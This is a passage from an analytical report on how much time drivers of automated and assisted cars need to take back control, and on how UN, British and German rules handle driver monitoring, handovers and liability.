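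The 4.5-to-5-second result therefore describes people who were at least partly watching the road, which a driver in conditional automation does not have to do. People who were actually reading their email still failed nearly one time in five, even with the longest window in the experiment. The experiment did not test them with ten seconds, and the traffic was moving at only 22 mph.

People in experiments may also watch the road more than ordinary owners would. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have learned when to look up because there were so many handovers in one drive. Many of the British magazine readers also kept glancing at the road. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors through real Dutch traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. The assessors were told they did not need to watch the road,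 but they generally kept watching. An owner who has used such a system every day for a year without trouble may behave differently, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

### When a longer window stops helping

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, tested whether giving everybody more time would help slow drivers, using a real car on a Swedish test track. After half an hour of apparently automated driving, with a hidden driver again controlling the car, the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal a stationary balloon car three seconds away. The test car would not brake or steer around it. One group of drivers had received the request to take over 18 seconds before they would reach the balloon car, and another group nine seconds before.

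Both groups took about the same time to look up, stop what they were doing and put their hands on the wheel. But the drivers who got the earlier request started braking sooner, some of them before the balloon car came back into view. Nobody in either group crashed.

Pipkorn and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment that used the same kind of obstacle and a near-perfect assisted driving system. Those drivers had supervised the car for half an hour and received no warning, and about a third crashed. Some said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. The comparison is only between separate experiments, and the participants in 2022 were all Volvo employees. Still, it weakens the case made by the respondents to the British consultation who wanted drivers to monitor the system throughout. A driver who is free to look away but gets a clear request in good time may do better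 than one who has been watching a car that never seems to need help.

Drivers use up some of the extra time by responding more slowly. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a review which found that each additional second of time budget adds about 0.27 seconds to the takeover time. Since the time budget is the takeover time plus the buffer left once the driver has taken control, raising it from seven seconds to ten should add about 0.8 seconds to the takeover time and 2.2 to the buffer. But the 0.27 figure comes mostly from experiments in which the danger was already visible when the alert sounded, so it may not hold for much longer windows.

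Most of a typical recommended time budget is buffer, the time left over after the driver has taken control. Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the time budgets that previous experiments had recommended. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds. Together they add up to 8.65 seconds, not far below the UN minimum, but individual recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

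Liang and colleagues also argue that a window can be too long. A driver who looks up at a very early alert may see nothing wrong, assume it was a false alarm and go back to reading. Drivers may also become complacent if the car always gives them far more time than they need. The review describes the relationship as an upside-down U, in which handovers improve as the time budget grows past the driver's takeover time, reach a peak and then slowly get worse.

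Nobody has yet measured which window length produces the best handovers. In one study in the review, researchers tried windows of up to 60 seconds and recommended 10. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds over 15. The review judges handovers on comfort and efficiency as well as safety. Its safety evidence mainly shows that extra time stops helping after a while, not that long windows cause crashes. A regulator therefore takes less risk by setting the minimum a few seconds too long than a few seconds too short.

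Explaining the alert might reduce the false-alarm problem. In the British study, the car's display only told participants to take control, and the researchers think some looked at it for more information. A driver who sees "roadworks in 500 metres" has less reason to dismiss an early request than one who only hears a beep.

### Fitting the window to the driver

A fixed window has to serve both the driver who is already looking ahead and the one who is busy with a puzzle book and pen. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 results from earlier studies, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The most common fixed time budget in experiments is seven seconds, but the 2013 study that helped establish this figure also found that drivers given only that long had low situation awareness.

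Liang and colleagues therefore favour *adaptive* windows. The car would predict the driver's takeover time from factors such as the traffic, where the driver is looking and what they are holding. It would then add a buffer to that time and issue the request that far in advance. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes a method of this kind, based on a simulator experiment with three levels of traffic and three activities. The experiment also examined how much buffer drivers preferred.

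The main difficulty is that the car has to make its prediction before the driver has done anything. Cameras can fail to track the driver's eyes or work poorly in low light, and sensors that measure mental state are still experimental. A prediction based on typical drivers is also likely to be least accurate for unusually slow ones, who are most at risk from an error. A buffer helps absorb such errors only if it is large enough.

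Adaptive windows also depend on the car detecting the problem early. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, limits them to situations that the car can detect well in advance, such as the end of a motorway, a construction area or severe weather. If something suddenly enters the lane, there is no time to give the driver, and the car needs to respond automatically. The UN regulation similarly requires the car to handle imminent collisions by itself.

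The best arrangement for a regulator is probably a fixed minimum window that the car can extend. An inspector can check a ten-second minimum on a test track with a stopwatch, whereas checking an adaptive window means judging the quality of the car's predictions. The minimum would also protect drivers when a prediction was wrong. There is little reason to let the car shorten it for alert drivers, because a driver who is ready after two seconds can already take over then. A shorter window would mainly benefit the manufacturer, whose car would not have to keep driving for as long.

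### Control returns before understanding

These windows are usually judged by when the driver takes control, but people often take control before they know what is going on around them. The Department for Transport study used eye-tracking glasses to record where participants looked from the alert until the end of 30 seconds of manual driving. On average, they looked at the road ahead for 22 to 24 seconds, the speedometer for about 1.7 seconds, the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second and the rear-view mirror for a quarter of a second. Five participants did not look at their mirrors in any of their drives.

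These drivers could see the roadworks but knew little about what was behind or beside them. A driver who brakes for a lower speed limit needs to know whether a lorry is following closely, and one whose lane is about to close needs to know whether there is a gap in the next lane. In terms of situation awareness, they had perceived too little of the scene to anticipate the rest. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also recorded the participants on an ordinary drive, since some may always neglect their mirrors. It is also limited because neither scenario required a lane change.

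Some participants were also slow to adjust their speed. About 17% at UCL and 10% at Loughborough did not reach a suitable speed within 30 seconds, either by slowing for the roadworks or by speeding up with the traffic. The side activities are a less likely explanation here, because UCL participants who had been doing nothing took 19 seconds on average to slow down after the speed limit sign came into view, as long as the Tetris players. Some UCL participants also found the simulator's steering difficult, so the equipment may have been part of the problem.

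Evidence from real roads suggests that the problem also occurs outside simulators. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road as much as they would in normal manual driving. The Department for Transport cites two other experiments. In one, people who had been doing complex tasks took 7 to 20 seconds just to perceive the scene adequately. In the other, drivers took about 40 seconds to regain fully stable control of the car. The three experiments measured different things, so their results do not form a single timeline, but most of these times are far longer than the three to five seconds in which the average British participant took over.

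Ten seconds therefore looks adequate for most drivers to get back in control of the car. The aim in the British bill also included regaining situation awareness, and ten seconds is probably too short for many drivers to do that. A longer window would only partly help, because drivers can end it early by taking over. A driver who starts steering after four seconds gives up the rest of the window, whether it is ten seconds long or twenty.

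## Rules that check whether the driver is ready

The United Nations regulation's attentiveness check at the handover is a partial remedy for drivers who take the wheel before they understand what is happening. The car also checks throughout the journey that the driver is available, a looser test that can detect a sleeping driver before a handover is needed.

### Two signs in thirty seconds

Sensors can easily tell whether the driver is in the seat and belted, and an empty seat triggers a transition demand after one second. But a driver in the seat may be asleep, so the car also has to check for signs of availability. Under the United Nations regulation, the driver counts as unavailable unless at least two separate criteria have each indicated availability in the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, conscious movements of the head or body, and use of a control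 that only the driver can operate. Someone reading a magazine blinks and moves, so they can pass this check for an hour without looking at the road.

Requiring two signs protects against a single misleading one, such as a sleeping driver's head rolling to one side. The protection is weaker if both signs come from the same sensor. For example, if one camera detects both blinking and eye closure, a fault in it could spoil both readings. The manufacturer has to justify its number and combination of criteria with documented evidence, which the testing body assesses. The availability provisions set no maximum error rate, so how accurate the system must be depends largely on the testing body.

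The car must immediately give a distinctive warning when the driver fails the check or when it can no longer monitor two criteria, for example because something is blocking the camera. Missing evidence about the driver therefore triggers the same warning as evidence that the driver is unavailable, so a manufacturer cannot treat a broken monitor as a pass.

The warning ends when the driver responds appropriately. If it continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand. Until then, a film on the built-in screen can keep playing.

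False alarms are a problem for any check that runs this often. Suppose a car wrongly fails an available driver in 1% of 30-second periods. There are 120 periods in an hour, so the driver would get an average of 1.2 false warnings an hour. At 0.1%, there would be one about every eight hours. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to choose criteria that are easy to pass, but a drowsy driver may also pass them.

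### Fifty-five seconds

The time limits in the regulation allow a surprisingly long gap between a driver falling asleep and the car starting to stop. In the worst case, the driver blinks, moves their head and then falls asleep straight away:

- For up to 30 seconds, the car still counts those two signs as recent.
- For up to 15 more seconds, it gives the availability warning.
- For at least ten more seconds, it issues the transition demand and keeps driving.

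The total is 55 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car covers almost two kilometres in that time.

The gap can be longer than this, because the manufacturer may extend the last stage beyond ten seconds, and a movement that the car wrongly classifies as conscious could restart the first stage. The gap can also be much shorter, because the car may classify the driver as unavailable at any time. A good detector of closed eyes could cut the first 30 seconds to a few.

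The 55-second gap without an available driver is tolerable only because the car is still doing all the driving. The gap arises only when nothing else happens that requires the driver. If the car detects roadworks ten seconds after the driver falls asleep, it issues a transition demand immediately, without waiting for the availability check to finish, and can start to stop ten seconds later. If a lorry is blocking the lane, the car brakes for it.

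The check therefore does little to speed up the response to a particular hazard. Its main benefit is that the car tries to get the driver back within 45 seconds of the driver falling asleep. Without the check, the driver could sleep undetected for an hour until the car reached roadworks, where it might have to stop in a live lane.

A driver who climbs into the back seat gets much less time. The car issues its demand after one second and can begin stopping after 11. The difference makes sense because a seat sensor leaves little doubt that the driver has gone, while the signs of sleep are indirect.

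### Looking up at the handover

The driver passes the attentiveness test at the handover by looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or directing their head movements mainly towards the driving task. A manufacturer can substitute equally safe criteria but must support its choice with evidence.

Attentiveness also affects how easily a driver can override the car by steering. The manufacturer must set a minimum force and duration for the steering input, and these must vary with factors that include the attentiveness criteria. Presumably, a driver who is looking at the road can take over with less force than one who knocks the wheel while reaching for a phone.

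This test can detect a driver who is still looking at Tetris, but a driver can pass it without having regained situation awareness. Most participants in the Department for Transport study hardly used their mirrors, and they would probably have met the first criterion without knowing whether a lorry was close behind them.

### Shorter checks for drivers who must watch

In assisted driving, the driver must do more than be available. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers these systems, requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The revised version, in force since 26 September 2025, sets the following limits for speeds above 10 km/h (UNECE, 2025).

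If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car must prompt them to look back. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. If the driver does not look back, the car must add a sound or vibration within three seconds, or intensify the one it is already using. Within five more seconds, it must alert the driver to take over the steering immediately. It must begin an automatic stop no later than ten seconds after the prompt first escalated. The stop must therefore begin at most 5 + 3 + 10 = 18 seconds after the driver looks away.

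The car must also ask for hands on the wheel after five seconds without them, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. On motorways, manufacturers may let drivers keep their hands off. The time a driver may look away then falls linearly from five seconds at 60 km/h to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. Even so, a car at 130 km/h travels about 126 metres before the first request, compared with 83 metres at 60 km/h.

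| Situation | Longest time before the first warning or demand | Time before the car begins to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional automation, driver leaves the seat | 1 s | 11 s |
| Conditional automation, driver falls asleep | 30 s | 55 s |
| Assisted driving, eyes off the road | 5 s | 18 s |
| Assisted driving, hands off but eyes on the road | 10 s | 30 s |
| Hands-free assisted driving at 130 km/h, eyes off the road | 3.5 s | 16.5 s |

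The times for conditional automation assume the manufacturer uses the minimum ten-second response window. The times for assisted driving are the latest the regulation allows.

Cars check drivers who have to watch the road much more often than drivers who are free to read, because an assisted car may not recognise a hazard at all. It relies on the driver to notice, so a few seconds of inattention can be dangerous. A car with conditional automation has to handle the road by itself between checks. The sensible interval between checks therefore depends more on how long the car can safely drive without human help than on how attentive people are.

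The two kinds of driving are also becoming harder to separate. In hands-free mode, an assisted car must prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel at least five seconds before it reaches a foreseeable limit. This gives the driver a short response window, although they should already be watching the road.

### When silence means yes

The revised regulation also lets an assisted car start some manoeuvres itself, such as changing lanes to pass a slower vehicle. The car announces the lane change and makes it unless the driver rejects it, so the driver has a veto window.

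The original 2024 version of No. 171 specified at least three seconds' notice of system-initiated manoeuvres only "where possible", though the period is often cited without that qualification. Most of that version's section on these manoeuvres was left blank. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) records a later vote, 41 to nil, to remove references to the manoeuvres from that version because they could mislead readers.

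Under the 2025 version, the car must aim to give the driver enough notice to understand both the manoeuvre and the traffic, but there is no fixed number of seconds. The notice depends on how complex the manoeuvre is and how many other road users are nearby. The driver must also have enough time to reject the manoeuvre by some easily accessible means. A three-second minimum elsewhere applies to the indicator, which warns other drivers, and can be shorter in some circumstances.

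Futurium's *Who Is in Control?*, a post on a European Commission forum, describes the veto window in the 2025 version as a fixed minimum of three seconds, probably because of a mix-up between these provisions. The post also raises the reasonable question of whether the same rule of thumb could guide oversight of AI in finance or healthcare, but the conditions around the veto window are more useful to copy than the three seconds.

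UNECE's text allows system-initiated manoeuvres only on motorways, and only while the car still requires hands on the wheel. The car may not start one if it has prompted the driver within the previous seven seconds to look at the road. It must also have detected the driver looking in the directions relevant to the manoeuvre shortly beforehand; otherwise, it cannot treat the driver's silence as permission. If the driver rejects the manoeuvre, the car cannot try it again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent.

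The car can also propose a manoeuvre and ask the driver to confirm it. In that case silence means no, and the car stays where it is. The two regulations between them contain several different defaults:

| What the car does | What happens if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
| Issues a transition demand | It keeps driving for at least ten seconds, then stops |
| Warns a supervising driver to pay attention | It escalates the warning, then stops |
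| Proposes a manoeuvre | It does not carry it out |
| Announces a manoeuvre | It carries it out |

A readiness check matters more for a veto window than for a transition demand. If nobody responds to a transition demand, the car stops, which may be unnecessary or happen in a bad place but is meant to reduce risk. Silence during a veto window lets the car go ahead with something no person has reviewed. Inattentive drivers are the most likely to stay silent, so without a check they would approve the most actions by default.

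Likewise, if the employee on the phone never sees her AI agent's announcement of the merger, her silence reveals nothing about whether she agrees.

### The Tempe crash

In 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car depended on an operator behind the wheel to supervise it, but nobody checked that the operator was watching.

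The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding in such situations, to avoid braking for false alarms, so it alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down towards a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

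The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's oversight of its operators. An in-car camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage.

A ten-second response window would not have helped, because the car did not detect that it needed help until just over a second before the collision. Only a check on the operator during the drive could have prepared her to respond. The UN limits for assisted driving did not exist in 2018 and would not have applied to an American test car, but they are a useful comparison. The operator's last look away from the road lasted about five seconds, so a five-second limit might have produced a warning only as she was looking up again. But the board found that she had been distracted throughout the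 trip, so a monitor that warned her each time and eventually ended the test would have had many earlier chances to intervene.

### A check every two-thirds of a mile

Railways have used a simpler kind of readiness check for much longer. A locomotive *alerter* is a device in the cab that sounds an alarm if the engineer has not done anything for a certain time, and stops the train if the engineer ignores the alarm. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets the interval in the United States with a formula:

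interval in seconds = 2,400 ÷ track speed in miles per hour

The interval is 40 seconds at 60 mph and one minute at 40 mph. The actual interval can be up to ten seconds longer or shorter, so an alerter at 60 mph may go off after 30 to 50 seconds. Below 20 mph, the interval is between 110 and 130 seconds. The copy of the rule on FindLaw in June 2026 contains the same formula.

Because the interval is inversely proportional to speed, the formula amounts to a fixed distance. A train moving at *v* miles per hour covers *v*/3,600 miles each second, so in 2,400/*v* seconds it covers 2,400/3,600, or two-thirds, of a mile (about 1.07 kilometres) at any speed. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers almost the same distance in the 30 seconds that the UN regulation allows between signs of availability, though this is surely a coincidence.

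Measuring the limit in distance makes sense for a train, because the danger depends on how many signals or crossings it could pass before anyone notices that the engineer is asleep. The UN limit of 30 seconds is the same at any speed, so a car in conditional automation travels more than twice as far between checks at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h. This matters less for the car, which can detect obstacles and brake for them, than it would for a train that relies on its engineer to do so.

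Several ordinary control actions, including moving the automatic brake handle, reset the alerter's timer, so it does not have to interrupt a busy engineer. On locomotives that entered service on or after 10 June 2013, a light or other visual signal must also appear at least five seconds before the alarm sounds, so an engineer who is watching can respond before the alarm.

But the alerter detects only that somebody has moved a control. An engineer with nothing else to do would have to reset a 40-second timer up to 90 times an hour, and an action repeated that often could easily become a reflex, like the instrument logging that Bainbridge described. A tired engineer might keep pressing the button for some time after they had stopped following the signals, and the alerter would not detect the lapse.

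A reset is even less informative if it does not come from the engineer. In *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01*, Herrmann told US railway inspectors how to enforce the requirement that the timer be reset manually. If an automatic process could reset it, the alerter might stay quiet even with nobody awake in the cab.

### How drivers get round the checks

Regulators expect drivers to try to trick assisted-driving systems, for example by tapping the steering wheel when the car prompts them to hold it and then letting go again. UNECE's revised rules name this trick and require manufacturers to design against it.

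Another trick is to glance at the road just long enough to silence the warning. A glance must last at least 200 milliseconds to count, and manufacturers must set a longer minimum if the situation requires it. If the driver looks back at the road and then looks away again for at least a second within the next two seconds, the car must immediately repeat its request. The car must also have a way to handle a series of short glances away.

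In hands-free mode, the car must react when the driver's gaze does not move for a significant time. A driver staring at the road this way may be daydreaming or falling asleep. A fixed gaze could also come from an object placed in front of the camera to fool it.

The car must lock the driver out of the system for at least 30 minutes of driving after an automatic stop, after two orders to take over the steering because of prolonged inattention, or after three escalated requests within half an hour. The original version of the rule required a lockout only after more than one automatic stop. A driver who has ignored several warnings is poorly suited to supervising the car, so the lockout is useful even if the next warning might have worked.

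While stationary, the car must also ask drivers to confirm that they have read and understood the information about system-initiated manoeuvres and the rest of the system. It must ask at least once a month, or at least once every three months if it can tell users apart, and it can skip drivers who it knows have already answered. This check is weak because drivers can confirm without reading the information, as people can with software licences.

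Better cameras would solve only some of these problems. The original version of No. 171 states that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A camera can detect where a driver is looking, but a driver can look straight at a hazard and assume that the car will deal with it, as some did in the test-track experiment with near-perfect assisted driving.

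Regulators also seem to have collected little evidence on how the checks perform on real roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), China's representative asked at a UN working party meeting in January 2026 whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them again. The head of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses for the technology and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations.

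Norway's representative welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but worried that its extension of hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. The working party adopted the draft at the same meeting. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the countries applying the UN regulations approved it in June.

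## National law and the 2026 UN regulation on the handover

UN Regulation No. 157 places its duties on the manufacturer, so it does not settle who is to blame if the driver takes over late or badly. That depends on national law, which differs between Britain and Germany.

### Who is to blame during a handover

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the *user-in-charge*. The Scottish Law Commission, which helped design the scheme, described this person as the human in the driving seat while the automated system is engaged. While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the company behind the self-driving system has to answer to the regulator. The user-in-charge still has a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

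The immunity ends when the person takes control or when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out, whichever comes first. Suppose the regulator gives drivers of a particular car ten seconds. A driver who takes the wheel after seven seconds is responsible for the driving from then on, while one who is asleep becomes responsible after ten, even though the car is still steering and braking itself to a halt. If the car stops in a live lane and a van runs into it, the sleeping driver could face prosecution.

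That threat gives people a reason to stay awake and within earshot of the alert, but it moves the blame to the user while the machine is still in control. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is performing the driving task. The FIA was commenting on the new UN rules, not British law, but a car bringing itself to a stop is still performing that task.

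The deadline also treats careless and slow drivers alike. If the British simulator study's estimate is right, about one in seventeen drivers reading a magazine would miss a ten-second deadline, and some of them would be doing their best. But a driver who grabs the wheel after four seconds gives up the immunity six seconds early, perhaps before looking in a mirror. A court might make allowances, but using most of the period to look around first is both legally safer and better driving.

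The Act does not say how many seconds the period must last. Davies explained in the 2024 letter that the right period depends on the use, so the requirements for each authorisation will set it. Because the immunity ends with the period, setting its length is a decision about criminal law as well as engineering. Cutting a window from ten seconds to eight would expose drivers to prosecution two seconds sooner. The government has yet to make most of these decisions. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it still had to develop the secondary legislation for authorising vehicles.

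Germany has no separate role of this kind. Under section 1a of its Road Traffic Act, whoever switches on the automated system still counts as the driver while the system steers. The car must signal the need to take over with a "sufficient time reserve", which the Act does not define in seconds. Section 1b lets the driver turn their attention away from traffic but requires them to stay ready to notice a demand to take over. They must then do so *unverzüglich*, a legal term meaning without culpable delay. A driver who takes fourteen seconds because they need to find their glasses and look around presumably has a better defence than one who takes as long because they kept reading.

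German drivers must also take over without a demand if obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International says the driver may read emails but must keep monitoring the driving process. Nobody can do both properly, but the "obvious" standard requires less than monitoring, since a person absorbed in email could still notice a burst tyre or smoke from the bonnet. Even so, German drivers are partly responsible for detecting trouble, whereas British drivers keep their immunity until the time to respond to a demand runs out.

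For automated lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157 sets the specific handover time that German law leaves out, and it does the same in Japan. China is writing a national rule based on the new global one. In January, the Chinese delegate said the national rule would have additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). These could include a fixed time. The United States has no federal rule on automated driving (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, 2025), so much depends on the individual states. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

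### Rules for every kind of self-driving car

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle rules forum adopted two documents with the same technical requirements. The requirements apply from Level 3 upwards and extend beyond motorway lane-keeping, so they could cover a self-driving car in a city centre. *UN Regulation No. 185* is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. *Global Technical Regulation No. 26* is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a global technical regulation as a non-binding template, with each country deciding whether and how to put it into its own law.

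Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force as of December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules should take effect in about a month, but the formal treaty notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, allows six months for objections. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. On that date, it will not bind any country that has objected or given notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation yet.

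The global technical regulation took effect as a template on the day of the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties in favour, including China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, with three abstentions and no votes against. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party should start a process to adopt some or all of the text, and a country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing. The American vote therefore does not create an American rule.

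None of the published summaries of the new rules mentions a minimum number of seconds for the handover. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces a meeting record in which Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The manufacturer therefore most likely has to justify the time it gives the driver. The text could still contain a minimum, because it does have some fixed thresholds. One drafting paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, for example, mentions a deceleration of 4 m/s².

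A *safety case* is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence meant to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls it the draft's "center of gravity". For a response window of twelve seconds, the manufacturer might make three claims:

- Nearly all the intended users can take over properly within twelve seconds.
- The car can keep driving safely for that long in every situation that leads to a transition demand.
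- It can stop safely if the person still hasn't taken over.

Experiments with drivers would support the first claim, and simulations, track tests and drives on real roads would support the other two. The authority would then judge whether the evidence was good enough. According to Sidley, it could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

### Fallback users and engaged users

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle software company, explains that the new rules divide automated driving features into those that need a *fallback user* and those that do not. A fallback user is a person who must be ready to drive when the system prompts them. Features that need one correspond roughly to conditional automation. If the fallback user is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, the new name for the result of a safe fallback.

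The *deactivation procedure* is the handover itself, in which control passes from the system to the user. Either one can start the procedure. A passenger in a car that needs no fallback user may also ask to drive, so the procedure is not limited to Level 3.

The system hands over only to a user who is *suitably engaged*, which is the new rules' version of attentiveness. Part of the test concerns where the user is looking. The draft required the user's gaze to be on "a" driving-task-relevant area, but in May 2026 the drafters changed this to "the" area for the final version. The accompanying guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, would divide that area into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the traffic, the user may need to look at only one zone or at several.

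This could correct a weakness in the older regulation, under which a driver can meet the requirement without checking the mirrors. A manufacturer whose car hands over just before a lane closes could now require the driver to look in the mirror and out of the side window first. But the guidance leaves manufacturers a lot of room to decide otherwise, and it cannot create new obligations. It is also unfinished, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

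### The October 2026 proposals

Less than four months after the vote, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were trying to tighten the handover provisions. Together with the European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit group, they submitted seven papers to the drafting group's October meeting in Sydney (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Under the central proposal, if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time expires, the car would have to end the deactivation procedure and carry out its safe fallback. According to AUTOCRYPT, the adopted rules already require a fallback when the user does not respond. The proposal would presumably also cover a user who responds, for example by taking hold of the wheel, but is still looking at a phone. If the user had started the handover, the car could go back to driving itself instead. In either case, it would have to tell the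 user promptly that the handover had been cancelled and why.

If there is too little time for a handover, the car would have to go straight to its fallback. This would stop a manufacturer from passing a problem to the driver through a transition demand that the driver has no time to meet.

Other proposals would bring the new rules closer to Regulation No. 157. The warning would have to appeal to more than one sense, continue until the handover finished, and escalate if the user was not re-engaging. The car would also suspend any film or game that it had allowed only because it was driving itself. As under the older regulation, this would not affect a magazine or the user's own phone.

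The proposed test of engagement is stricter in most respects. Users would have to respond appropriately to the transfer of control and be physically in position to operate the controls, and the car could require them to look at several areas. The test is looser in one respect, because being in position would replace the current requirement to touch the steering wheel. This change would matter little, since a hand on the wheel is almost no evidence that the person has understood the traffic.

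Another proposal would let the car keep helping after the user starts to drive. The car would gradually reduce its control as the user took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. This would help drivers who take control before they know what is around them, but it could confuse them about who is steering. Regulation No. 157 forbids an automatic switch to assisted driving after a takeover, apparently for this reason, so the car would need to make it very clear that it is helping.

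One of the papers proposes a clarification of when a system-initiated handover begins, which the adopted text does not clearly define. A car might play the message "roadworks in two kilometres, please get ready" and issue the actual demand a minute later. Under the proposal, the early notice would not count as the start. Without that clarification, a manufacturer could claim to have given the driver more than a minute when the driver had only a few seconds to respond to the demand itself. Any rule about response time needs a definition like this, whether or not it specifies a length of time.

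The summaries of the seven papers don't mention a minimum number of seconds either, only the time available. The papers are requests for changes, and the drafting group scheduled its next session for December in The Hague. Britain has listed open questions about what should follow a failed handover, including whether and how the feature should switch off once the car has stopped. Under Regulation No. 157, which covers only one type of system, the system stays off until the driver restarts the engine.

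### A fixed number or a justified one

A fixed minimum is easy to test, and manufacturers know what a car will have to do before they start designing it. In comments to NHTSA, the US carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), supported adopting the global rules but objected that they give no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, which could leave manufacturers testing without a defined end. It also pointed out that American safety standards must by law use objective, measurable terms. A requirement of "at least ten seconds" meets that description, although the association did not ask for a fixed response window and wants manufacturers to be free to choose how they meet a safety goal.

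Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation on the opposite side of the debate, had a similar worry. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly steps in after a car is on the road. Consumer Reports argued that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides what is safe enough. If manufacturers are to justify their own response windows, an authority must therefore be able and willing to reject a bad justification. The carmakers doubt that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess these systems in all the situations the systems will meet. If the carmakers are right, that is a reason to be cautious about all safety cases, including those their own members would write.

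The workload becomes clearer from the number of drivers a manufacturer would have to test. Suppose it claims that a share *p* of users can take over within its window, and it tests *n* randomly chosen drivers, all of whom succeed. If the true share were only *p*, the chance of this perfect result would be *p*ⁿ. To support the claim with 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

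| Share of users who can take over in time | Drivers needed if every one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Showing that 99% of drivers would take over in time requires testing 299 drivers if none fail, and 473 if one does. Testing fewer people several times each is a poor substitute, because slow responses tend to come from the same individuals. The Department for Transport study analysed 87 people, so even if all of them had taken over in time, it could have shown only that about 97% of similar drivers would. A manufacturer that tested thirty of its own engineers would have shown very little about the public.

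The draft guidance partly addresses this. One European Commission proposal says that test users should reflect the range of people likely to use the system, not only engineers, and encourages manufacturers to support their choice of numbers with calculations. For tests of the fallback response, however, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a revision that removed the references to user numbers and statistical methods. The manufacturer would instead explain why it chose the scenarios. An authority reviewing the safety case would have to decide for itself how many drivers were enough.

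With a fixed number, the regulator does this work once for all manufacturers. But it may do the work badly or never publish its reasoning, as seems to have happened with the ten seconds. With a safety case, somebody at least has to write the argument down, but the public may never see it, since the carmakers' association is already concerned about protecting confidential business information.

The best argument for a justified window is that no single number fits every use. Hua and colleagues found no universally accepted threshold for a safe takeover time. They conclude that ten seconds is often enough for drivers doing an undemanding side activity, but that sudden obstacles, city driving or deeply absorbing activities may require longer. A rule that covers motorways, city streets and future vehicles cannot sensibly set ten seconds for all of them. Setting the limit for the most difficult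 case would rule out systems that are safe with less time, and shortening it to suit the easiest case would leave almost everyone else unprotected.

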